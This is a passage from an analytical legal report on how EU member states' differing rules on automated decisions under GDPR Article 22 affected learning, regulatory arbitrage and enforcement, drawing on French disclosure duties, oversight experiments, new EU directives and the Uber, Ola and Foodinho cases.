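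If the differences caused real confusion, there should be evidence that companies delayed or dropped automated services in some countries, that regulators and courts reached contradictory results on similar facts, and that legal costs rose with the number of countries served. General complaints about the GDPR would not be enough, because many of its duties are the same everywhere.

### Weak enforcement

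Almost two decades before the GDPR began to apply, Bygrave, a Norway-based legal scholar, doubted that the 1995 directive's rule on automated decisions would have much practical effect. The rule applied only if there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. If any condition failed, the person had no right under the rule. Bygrave compared it to a "house of cards" that was easy to topple, and added that there was little authoritative guidance on what the conditions meant.

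The condition about personal aspects shows the problem. In Bygrave's view, the rule did not apply if a bank's computer refused to pay out cash because the account was empty, but did apply if the computer had analysed the customer's payment history. He found no obvious answer for a pension decision based only on income and assets, though he leaned towards including it. The woman whose benefit claim failed because of an outdated income figure would have been in much the same position, since she would have had to argue that comparing her income with a limit evaluated her personality.

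Few people seem to have tried to use the directive's rule. FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity, looked for case law on it and found none. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave reported that the few court cases on the rule and its successor tended to end with a finding that the system was not fully automated. His examples concerned credit scores in Germany, a psychological questionnaire for gun licence applicants in the Netherlands, and software that assessed jobseekers' prospects in Austria.

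Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, a Brussels Privacy Hub working paper, concluded that Article 22 had also become "an unenforceable second-class right". They noted that neither version of the rule had ever been central to a CJEU case. They added that enforcement is difficult in practice because nobody has to tell a person whether a human took part in the decision about her, so she may not know whether Article 22 applies.

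A well-known 2020 ruling against SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud, did little to clarify Article 22 of the GDPR. The court in The Hague based its ruling on the European Convention on Human Rights. As Lazcoz and de Hert point out, it did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR, because it did not need to.

Bygrave's work suggests another reason national texts might matter little. In 2000 he expected the rule to affect companies more than public authorities, because many countries already gave people broad rights of appeal against official decisions. In his later chapter he argued that human rights and administrative law often require a right of review even where a statute authorises automation. If so, a Dutch or Swedish claimant may get a proper review whatever safeguards the authorising law contains.

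This reading is somewhat weaker since the CJEU's judgments of 2023 and 2025, which came after all the cases in Bygrave's chapter. On the view Bygrave now considers better, the GDPR had already removed one of the conditions in his "house of cards", because Article 22 also covers automated decisions that do not evaluate personal aspects.

Regulators have also taken some action. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the Italian authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million in 2021, partly for failing to give its riders the safeguards in Article 22(3). They saw grounds for optimism and proposed treating human intervention less as something for individuals to demand and more as a duty that controllers must plan and document in their impact assessments.

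Fines and judgments also do not fully measure a law's effect. If Finnish authorities documented their rules and published their deployment decisions because the 2023 acts required it, those acts had an effect even if no court ever heard a case about them. Private companies may comply less when they expect no inspection, and Castets-Renard doubted that many data protection authorities had the resources to examine complex algorithms seriously.

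The clearest test would compare what happens to similar people in countries with different laws. If a French and a Dutch claimant received equally informative letters and had equally good chances of getting a mistake corrected, the differences between their laws would matter little. A low number of fines and cases would be weaker evidence of this, because it could also mean that most organisations comply.

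### The facts in dispute

These readings can be true of different parts of the record. Finland's public authorities might teach other governments something while online lenders look for a lenient regulator, and a start-up could waste money studying a national rule that nobody enforces. To find out how far each reading holds, one has to answer three questions of fact:

- **Did anyone learn from the differences?** A positive answer needs lawmakers or regulators who changed a rule because of measured results, in their own country or another.
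- **Did anyone exploit the gaps?** The best evidence would be companies that chose a location, or restructured their decisions, to avoid a stricter safeguard or regulator.
- **Did the gaps cause uncertainty and cost?** This requires costs that come from differences between national laws, separate from the cost of complying with the GDPR as a whole.

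## Whether the differences produced learning

Differences between national laws count as policy experimentation only if somebody measured how the safeguards worked and lawmakers used the results. Very little measuring took place. Since 2023 the EU has passed three laws with stronger rights to explanation or human review than the GDPR's text offers. Their drafters had almost no national results to work from, and the clearest influence on these laws is the GDPR itself.

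### Compliance with the French disclosure duties

France is the obvious country to check for results, because its duties to give notice, explain decisions and publish the rules behind algorithms date from 2016. Lanna counts the disclosure of source code as a further duty. There appears to be no audit that lists the algorithms covered by these duties and counts how many authorities comply. In 2024 the Defender of Rights was still asking the government for a national survey of compliance with the duty to publish.

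One obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of the algorithms. Pénicaud, Domagala and Chignard recall that the state first released the code of its university admissions algorithm, in 2016, as scanned PDF files, which developers could not analyse without rewriting the code in machine-readable form. In the summer of 2020 Etalab, the government's data taskforce, set up a working group with officials from the education ministry, the customs department and the cities of Antibes and Lyon. An article republished by LaLIST (2021) explains that agencies struggled to list their algorithms, partly because they had little guidance on what to include. That December, according to *Réaliser l'inventaire des algorithmes publics* (DINUM, 2021), the state's digital directorate promised an inventory and admitted that the authorities had only a partial view of the systems in use. Three years later, some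 of the observers whom the Defender cites considered the publication duty, with a few exceptions, a "dead letter".

By 2026 there were at least two counts. Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of the volunteer group Observatoire des algorithmes publics, presented one to a parliamentary inquiry in March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026). The group had listed 120 algorithms and found budget information for 14 of them. Seventy volunteers contributed to the 2025 edition. Pénicaud stressed that the group does not audit the systems. In April three state inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), counted more than 140 AI products in the French state and said their count was also incomplete.

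Neither figure gives a compliance rate, because the total number of systems is unknown. According to Pénicaud, the Dutch inventory contains 1,384 systems. France has nearly four times the population of the Netherlands and is unlikely to use fewer than a tenth as many algorithms, so the French list probably reflects what 70 volunteers could find.

The national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2024), came closer to a graded assessment. For *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques*, it sent a questionnaire to most of the teams running AI projects in the economy and finance ministry and scored the 21 replies from 0 to 5. Transparency averaged 2.1. A project typically reaches level 2 when there is an AI charter and level 3 when its specifications and code are public, so the average project had principles but had published little.

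The scores varied widely. The tax administration got 1.6 for transparency, and the auditors thought this might be because it wanted to keep its inspection methods confidential. Signaux faibles, a system that looks for companies at risk of failure, did much better. It has public documentation and shows the officials who use it which variables most influenced each result. But the scores are based on the teams' own reports, and they do not show whether anyone affected by a decision received the notice or explanation that French law requires.

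Better compliance would have made experiments possible within France. The Defender points out that if authorities of the same type, such as the regions, published their rules, outsiders could compare the policy choices behind them. For instance, two cities may give very different weight to time on the waiting list when they rank families for nursery places, and parents currently have no easy way to find that out.

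### How often people use their rights

Figures on requests for explanation or human review are just as scarce. The Defender receives few complaints about algorithms. It thinks this is because people cannot see how the authority reached a decision, so they complain about the outcome instead. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that people are satisfied. Even a count of formal requests would miss some, because officials may not recognise a request that does not cite the right article of the administrative code. The Defender also notes that people know little about this right.

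Germany has only a forecast, from a Bundestag committee that expected 20,000 challenges to credit scores each year. At 15 minutes each, these would occupy roughly three full-time employees in the whole country. The new rules are only weeks old, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right. If lenders and credit agencies record how many people challenge a score and how many decisions change as a result, Germany will have better data on human review than any other member state seems to have now. The motion in the Bavarian parliament for an early evaluation is a reason for some optimism.

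No study appears to compare outcomes before and after a national safeguard took effect, or between countries with different safeguards, although the laws offered good opportunities to do so. Since 1 July 2020, French authorities have risked having a fully automated decision annulled if it lacks a notice, so researchers could have compared samples of letters from just before and after that date. Finland gave existing systems 18 months to comply with its 2023 rules. Researchers could have compared authorities that adapted early with those that waited, provided both had already been recording their errors in the same way.

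### Whether human reviewers correct errors

Researchers have studied human oversight more thoroughly, but their experiments do not test any particular national law. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination.

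The European Commission's Policy Lab has summarised this project twice. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both can be true, since people who ignore most advice may ignore good and bad advice equally often. But the two summaries suggest different remedies. Reviewers who trust the software too much may need more time or better training, whereas reviewers who ignore it and follow their own preferences can introduce a bias that the software did not have. EU Policy Lab (2025) also noted that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it, which suggests that better software helped more than human oversight did.

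Other experiments are also discouraging. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect outputs. Walter complained that the draft act did not consider human error in supervision. This was slightly unfair, because the draft already required that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system, but awareness helps little if people cannot spot the errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after the algorithm was explained to them. The article also mentions child welfare experts who did correct bad algorithmic advice. They may have had information about the families that the software lacked.

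These results are stronger evidence against routine oversight than against review on request. In the Italian and German experiment, the professionals had to notice discrimination without anyone complaining. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the person affected asks for the review and can supply new information. An official who has a letter from the woman with the outdated income figure, and proof that she lost her job, has a much easier task than a bank employee looking for bias in a long series of recommendations. The experiments suggest that an organisation should not escape Article 22 simply because an employee looks at each result, but they do not show that the right to human intervention is useless.

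The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, similarly warns that including a human is unlikely on its own to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025). This is often because organisations set up the oversight badly or the reviewer lacks control over the system. The Defender cites Winston Maxwell's argument that incentives also matter, because a reviewer may have to explain to a manager why they rejected a recommendation but can accept one without giving reasons.

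An organisation could test its own reviewers with fairly little effort by adding 20 files with known errors to a month's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The Defender mentions proposals for "effectiveness tests" of this general kind, and Walter would allow human oversight as a safeguard only where it has proved effective in the given case. None of the national laws on automated decisions described so far requires such a test.

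### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work applies to companies such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, whose software allocates jobs, influences pay and can lock a worker out of her account. Under Article 11, the worker can get an explanation of any decision made or supported by an automated system, and can discuss the reasons with a contact person at the company. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. Article 10 requires humans to make the most serious decisions, such as closing an account. It also protects the staff who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including when they overrule it, which partly solves the problem Maxwell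 describes.

These rights are stronger than those in Article 22 of the GDPR, mainly because they also cover decisions that software merely supports. A platform therefore cannot avoid giving an explanation by having an employee approve the result.

There is good evidence that the drafters built on the GDPR. *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, by Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, describes Article 22 as part of the groundwork for the Commission's 2021 proposal. The directive also rests partly on the EU's power to legislate on data protection and presents its rules as more specific than the GDPR's. The paper explains that data protection attracted platform workers because they can use these rights without first proving that they are employees, which platforms often dispute. It adds that cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers had exposed difficulties with Article 22's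 drafting. The drafters could learn from those cases, but the lesson concerned a weakness in the common EU rule.

#### Spain's law of 2021

Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders is the best candidate for a national model for the directive. It presumes that riders are employees and requires companies, including those that are not platforms, to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The directive also contains a presumption of employment and gives workers' representatives information about the platform's automated systems. The Commission's officials almost certainly knew the Spanish law when they drafted these provisions.

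However, the dates make it hard to support a strong claim of Spanish influence. The Commission began consulting employers and unions in February 2021, before the Spanish government adopted its decree in May. The Spanish rules took effect in August, and the Commission presented its proposal on 9 December. Even if the Commission copied the Spanish text, it could not have learned from Spanish results, because less than four months was too short to find out whether works councils understood the information or whether it improved working conditions.

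Spain had another chance to shape the directive in the second half of 2023, when it held the Council presidency and led the governments' negotiations with the European Parliament. That gave it influence over the outcome, but does not show that a particular clause came from Spanish law. The directive's preamble does not name Spain or any other state as a model. The directive also gives individual workers rights to an explanation and a review that are absent from the 2021 Spanish law, which provides for informing works councils.

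### The Consumer Credit Directive

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Article 18 gives an applicant a right to human intervention if the lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether she can repay. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, state her point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns her down must tell her if it used automated processing and how she can contest the decision.

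The directive considerably improves the position of the rejected applicant at the Dublin bank. She no longer has to show that software alone refused her, because the directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing.

Nearly all of this comes from the GDPR. The directive takes the three protections in Article 22(3), adds the explanation mentioned in recital 71, and drops the word "solely". The SCHUFA judgment probably did not influence the directive, because the EU adopted it in October 2023, about seven weeks before the CJEU ruled.

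### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such article, and the European Parliament added one in 2023.

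Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, regard Article 86 as a full right to explanation and as more explicit than the GDPR. They also expect it to be hard to apply to very complex or proprietary systems.

Article 86 of the AI Act resembles the French duty to explain, which also applies when an official makes the decision. But it does not require the organisation to disclose the source of the data or the weights, and it does not give the person a right to human review. It also covers only AI systems, and the act's preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. French law covers a program that compares a claimant's income with a fixed limit, but Article 86 probably does not, so the AI Act would not help the woman with the outdated income figure.

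### Copying and resemblance

All three EU laws cover decisions in which a human took part, as French administrative law already did, but this does not show that the EU adopted the French approach after seeing it work. Critics such as Bygrave had been pointing out the weakness of the "solely" condition since at least 2000, so a competent drafter who wanted to strengthen Article 22 would have considered removing it even without a French example. France also had no figures on how well its approach worked, so the EU could have copied the wording but not learned from the results.

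The clearest documented case of borrowing is still the Commission's 1990 draft, which copied the wording of the 1978 French law, but it doesn't show that anyone had compared results. The only evidence linking Slovenia's abandoned human rights assessment to Article 27 of the AI Act is that the two ideas are similar.

EU law and court rulings have also prompted national proposals and rules. In 2024 France's Defender of Rights recommended creating a right to explanation for all administrative decisions that are partly or fully automated, citing the AI Act and the Constitutional Council's 2018 ruling. Germany's new rules on credit scoring followed the SCHUFA judgment and the Consumer Credit Directive.

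Finland perhaps has the best claim to have learned from experience, because it adopted its 2023 rules in response to years of criticism from its Constitutional Law Committee. The process was careful, but it relied on legal analysis of Finland's own problems rather than a comparison of outcomes with other countries.

French legislators have at least begun to ask what other countries do. At the March 2026 hearing, Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of the inquiry, asked which countries were furthest ahead in the democratic control of public algorithms, and Pénicaud named Britain and the Netherlands. She said the British have a central inventory and prefer to fix security flaws in an algorithm rather than refuse to publish it. French authorities had cited security as a reason to withhold the algorithm of Parcoursup, the university admissions platform, and a court had accepted that reason, according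 to Philippe Latombe, another member of the inquiry. Pénicaud added that the large Dutch inventory had not prevented a recent scandal over a predictive system, which suggests that the number of published algorithms is not a reliable measure of how well people are protected.

### How far states have implemented the directives

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the Consumer Credit Directive into national law. The German parliament adopted its act in April 2026, about five months late but in time for the rules to apply in November 2026.

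Progress was slower on the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026. In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) still described implementation across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft law by then, but expected its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. The German government was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

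The two directives leave states different amounts of freedom. The Consumer Credit Directive generally bars national rules that diverge from it on the matters it covers, so rejected applicants should have much the same rights everywhere. Some variation can still arise through the GDPR's opening clause, which Germany used to add its own limits on the data used in credit scores.

The Platform Work Directive sets only minimum standards. Earlier drafts listed specific signs that a platform controls its workers, but the final text leaves states to define when a platform counts as an employer, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains. A courier who works the same way in two countries could be an employee in one and self-employed in the other. This difference matters less for automated decisions than for pay or holidays, because the rights to explanation and review also protect the self-employed.

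States can also decide whether to give similar rights to other workers. As of May 2026, Germany did not plan to, whereas Spain already requires employers well beyond platforms to inform works councils about algorithms. A German warehouse worker whose shifts depend on software may therefore have fewer rights than a courier who delivers the warehouse's parcels through an app. The Czech draft would require platforms that employ workers in the country to register with the State Labour Inspection Office, wherever they are incorporated. Before the deadline, Parekh and Bell warned employers in *EU Platform Work Directive* that it was uncertain how states would use their discretion.

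This time there is more organised contact between the people writing the national laws. According to DLA Piper, the German labour ministry was exchanging views with other member states and taking part in a Commission expert group and workshops. Sabel and Zeitlin would hope for this kind of contact, but its purpose was to make the national laws consistent, and nobody had results to compare yet. Unions are also sharing information. Wray's *The Platform Work Directive* (2026) is an article-by-article guide for unions with a chapter on algorithmic management, and it could help a clause won by unions in one country spread to others.

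The directive also requires some of the measurement that Article 22 never required. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The first evaluations should be ready by the end of 2028, and the Commission must review the directive by December 2029. Platforms must share the evaluations with the representatives and, on request, with workers and the national authorities, but they do not have to publish them. Anyone who wants to compare the effects of Spanish and Czech rules will first have to persuade the authorities in both countries to request the evaluations and release their contents.

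## Whether companies exploited the differences

Critics use the word "arbitrage" for three things companies might do. A company might move to a member state whose law authorises automated decisions on easy terms. It might gain from a slow or lenient lead authority, whether or not it chose the country for that reason. Or it might stay where it is and pay an employee to approve all of the software's output, to escape Article 22. Only the first takes advantage of the national laws that Article 22(2)(b) permits.

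Showing that a company moved for a weaker law would require evidence that it changed its establishment soon after a law changed, and ideally a document giving the reason. To test whether the host country's authority is lenient, one would compare how long similar complaints take, and how mildly they end, there and elsewhere. The best evidence of whether human reviewers are only nominal is how long they spend on each case, what information they see and how often they overrule the software. Companies hold those records, so they usually come out only in an investigation or a lawsuit.

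### Uber's automatic deactivations

The best-documented case about a lead authority concerns Uber, whose software tracked drivers' driving and passenger ratings. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low ratings could also lose access to the app temporarily, or permanently if their ratings stayed low. In the Dutch data protection authority's view, no human assessed these cases before drivers lost their income from the app.

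In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French authority, the CNIL, and added to the complaint in 2021. It represented 171 drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the case under the one-stop shop. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes close cooperation with the Dutch authority during the investigation and when the authorities examined the draft decision.

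The complaint covered several subjects, and the Dutch authority dealt with them one at a time. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. It decided on automatic deactivation last, on 17 August 2026, and announced the decision four days later. The €824,990,000 fine also covered inadequate information about the automated decisions. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling ranks it second among GDPR fines, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that it amounts to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

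Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. In a statement printed in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

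The point about brief suspensions may be Uber's best, because Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A driver who loses an hour's work has a weaker case than one who loses a week's income, so the length of the suspensions could matter on appeal. The figure of 126 helps Uber less, because it covers only one year out of five and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. For the same reason, it is unfair to divide the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver. A fair calculation needs the total number of drivers affected, which the authority has not published.

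The Dutch authority agrees that Uber has stopped the practice, which makes the decision look late but does not excuse the earlier conduct.

### Six years from complaint to decision

The French drivers waited about six years for a decision on their deactivations. Forwarding the case to the Dutch authority seems to have taken relatively little of that time. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Dutch investigation into the part about data transfers began in April 2021, after the CNIL had forwarded the complaint. The four weeks for other authorities to object add little. Most of the delay probably came from the Dutch investigation and drafting, perhaps because the authority dealt with the subjects one at a time.

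Uber may not have gained financially from the delay. The GDPR's maximum fine for a large company depends on its revenue in the year before the decision, and Uber has grown quickly. A fine of 1.85% of its 2022 revenue, which was about $32 billion, would have been roughly $590 million instead of $966 million. The drivers have done worse, because none of the fine goes to them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek data from Uber, was still preparing a class action for compensation in August 2026.

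The Dutch authority would probably not have imposed a fine this large if host countries reliably protected their companies. There is also no sign that Uber chose the Netherlands because of its regulator, since it ran its international business from Amsterdam for several years before the GDPR began to apply. But the Netherlands is only one host country, and most of the criticism concerns Ireland.

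The Irish record is mixed. Ireland imposed the largest GDPR fine, on Meta, and in September 2026 it fined Google €403 million over location data. However, the Irish authority's draft decision on Meta contained no fine. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board ordered it to impose one. In an earlier case, against WhatsApp, the Irish authority proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, and the fine was €225 million after the board intervened. These cases are fairly good evidence both that Ireland proposed milder penalties than its peers wanted and that the one-stop shop allowed those peers to correct it.

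Under the one-stop shop, other authorities can object to a draft decision, but they have no comparable remedy when the lead authority is slow to produce one. The Google inquiry, which Ireland opened in February 2020, took about as long as the Dutch case against Uber. None of these Irish cases was about Article 22.

### Foodinho: a local authority acts alone

Foodinho delivers food in Italy for Glovo, a group whose parent company, GlovoApp23, is Spanish. In November 2019 the Spanish authority agreed that Italy was competent because the riders concerned worked only there, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. Spain might otherwise have led any case about the riders, because the parent company is Spanish. Italy fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021.

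Foodinho's software scored riders and let those with higher scores book working hours first. Another system, Jarvis, allocated the orders. The Garante accepted that both systems were necessary for the contract with the riders, so an exception in Article 22(2) applied. However, Foodinho had not provided the three protections that go with that exception. The Garante also involved its Spanish counterpart, which examined the parent company's practices in a separate proceeding. That proceeding was still pending when the law firm Willkie (2021) described the case.

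A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive because it came to 7.29% of Foodinho's turnover, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo. In September 2023 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, held that judges may change the amount of a fine as well as annul it. The GDPR's maximum for such breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a small company can lawfully be fined more than 4% of its turnover.

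According to the Corte di Cassazione's *Ordinanza n. 27189 del 22/09/2023* (2023), whether a foreign parent directs the processing or the local company acts for itself is a question of fact. On that approach, a group cannot choose its lead authority simply by naming one of its companies as controller in its contracts.

The second Italian case followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider who had a fatal road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. Glovo's system then sent a message that his account was closed. Foodinho said an employee had disabled the account by hand to stop others from using it, and that the standard message had gone out by mistake. Inspectors also gathered information about the wider system, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reports that Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861 during 2022.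 Only about 36,500 couriers made a delivery that year, so either the company blocked some of them more than once or many of the blocked accounts were inactive.

The inspectors also obtained the weights behind the riders' scores. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work at busy times for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. Other cities had different weights, so a rider who moved from one city to another could have been ranked differently for the same work, even though the law was the same.

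Glovo also varied its automated system by country. The parent company supplies one platform to the whole group, and its list of reasons for blocking a courier included "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments". Foodinho told the inspectors that the reasons in use varied by country, that it used neither of these in Italy, and that it had asked the parent to disable them there. Foodinho may have avoided "Many reassignments" because Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders for refusing work, but the company mentioned only preventing misuse of the platform.

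Glovo could respond to different national rules without relocating, because it could switch a function off in one country and leave it on in another. If Italian law was the reason the function was off in Italy, its protection did not spread through the group as California's emission standards spread through the car industry. Riders elsewhere may have lost work for reasons that Foodinho did not use in Italy.

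Italy fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound (2024), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The company said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay the fine at a reduced rate, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

The second investigation took just over two years from Galassi's death, about a third as long as the Uber case. An authority that can send inspectors to a local office and needs no agreement from its counterparts has obvious advantages. But Foodinho had continued several of the practices for which Italy fined it in 2021, so a fast decision did not by itself bring compliance. A purely local case also leaves riders in other countries without a decision. As a partial remedy, the campaign network EDRi suggests in *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against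 Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* that unions and other groups elsewhere use the Italian findings instead of repeating the investigation.

### Comparing the authorities

The Uber and Foodinho cases cannot show whether host authorities are slower in general, and good comparative figures are scarce. Rijo reports that 0.03% of Dutch cases ended in a fine, according to EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023. The campaign group noyb puts the EU average at 1.3%. The Dutch authority seems to concentrate on a few large cases, since it has also imposed the second-largest fine in the GDPR's history. Authorities may also count cases differently, and one that registers every letter as a case will report a tiny percentage ending in fines.

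The amount fined is not a reliable measure either. Authorities across the European Economic Area imposed fines of about €1.15 billion in 2025. But according to a May 2026 analysis, which Rijo also cites, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion imposed under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge. Uber's €290 million fine is among those under appeal, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). A company that expects to overturn or reduce a fine has less reason to fear it, whichever country imposes it.

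Resources are a particular problem for host countries. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that growing numbers of complaints, partly due to AI, were straining the authorities' resources. A host authority gets its budget from one country, but its workload depends on where the companies it supervises have customers. Dutch taxpayers, for example, paid for an investigation that began with complaints from French drivers. A government could save money by understaffing such an authority, and most of the people who waited longer as a result would live abroad. A budget set for that reason would be a form of leniency, even if every official worked hard.

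A proper test of this would compare how long different authorities take to produce a draft decision on similar complaints and how many staff they assign to cross-border cases. Comparing budgets alone would not be enough, because the Irish authority supervises far more large technology companies than most of its counterparts.

### The new deadlines for cross-border cases

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure that will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months for a cross-border investigation, extendable by up to 12 months in complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules on what a complaint must contain and requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues early. The company and the complainant each have a right to comment before a decision.

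The deadlines would have required a much earlier decision in the French drivers' case. If the period had started in April 2021, when the Dutch investigation into data transfers began, even the extended limit of 27 months would have expired in July 2023. The authority decided on the deactivations more than three years after that date. Early sharing might also save time, because a disagreement about the scope of a case is easier to settle before the lead authority has spent years on it.

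The regulation does not change how the lead authority is chosen, and it does not provide extra staff. An authority with too few investigators could meet the deadlines by narrowing its cases. The Dutch authority, for instance, might have examined suspensions for suspected fraud and left out low ratings. Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object. That makes sense when someone only wants a copy of their data, but less so when a company suspended thousands of people automatically and stopped only after somebody complained.

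### Employees who approve what the software proposes

Uber was also a party to the leading judgments on nominal human review. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian-owned ride-hailing company. The drivers were mostly British. Their union, ADCU, explains that they could sue in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. Concentrating control in one country therefore has a disadvantage for companies, because drivers from several countries can sue them in the same place.

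One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that software only detected suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team took the final decision. Its internal rules required them to consider other facts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that the appeal court rejected this defence for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him first, which made real human involvement plausible.

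The lower court had accepted Uber's account of human review, but the appeal court did not consider the reviews "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

A driver cannot see what an employee did with his file, so the court reasonably held Uber's failure to explain the review against the company. But the test may be too easy to pass, since a company could hold a ten-minute interview and then follow the software anyway. An interview shows that the driver had a hearing, but not that the interviewer had the authority or willingness to change the result.

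The court did not find that Uber had created its risk team to avoid Article 22. A company may sincerely believe that its employees check the software, even if they add very little. The driver loses his account either way, but "arbitrage" implies a deliberate choice, and proving that choice would require internal documents about why the company introduced the review.

Companies have a reason to add a human reviewer, because the court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 to solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. If that reading prevailed, adding a human reviewer would no longer free a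 company from explaining its software. The EU's rules on platform work already take this approach.

Where the right did apply, the court enforced it. It gave Ola two months to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores, according to Lomas (2023) in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge the decisions, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Neither company could withhold everything as a trade secret. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 (Eurofound, 2023).

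These drivers had a judgment on Article 22 more than three years before the Dutch authority fined Uber. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the court had to decide only about individual drivers, while the authority examined practices across Europe and consulted its counterparts. Still, the gap suggests that a small group with a good lawyer may get an answer sooner by suing than by complaining to a regulator.

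### The United Kingdom as a test

None of the cases against Uber, Ola and Foodinho depended on a weak national authorising law. The Dutch exemption excludes profiling, so it would not have helped Uber, and Foodinho relied on its contracts with riders. A company that can use the contract exception has little reason to move to another member state for a more generous statute, and the public record contains no clear example of a company moving for that reason.

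The United Kingdom is a better test, because it kept the EU's text after Brexit and then changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles apply to the same kind of decision, though a minister can now define "meaningful" human involvement by regulation. The controller must tell people about the decision and give them the three protections in Article 22(3).

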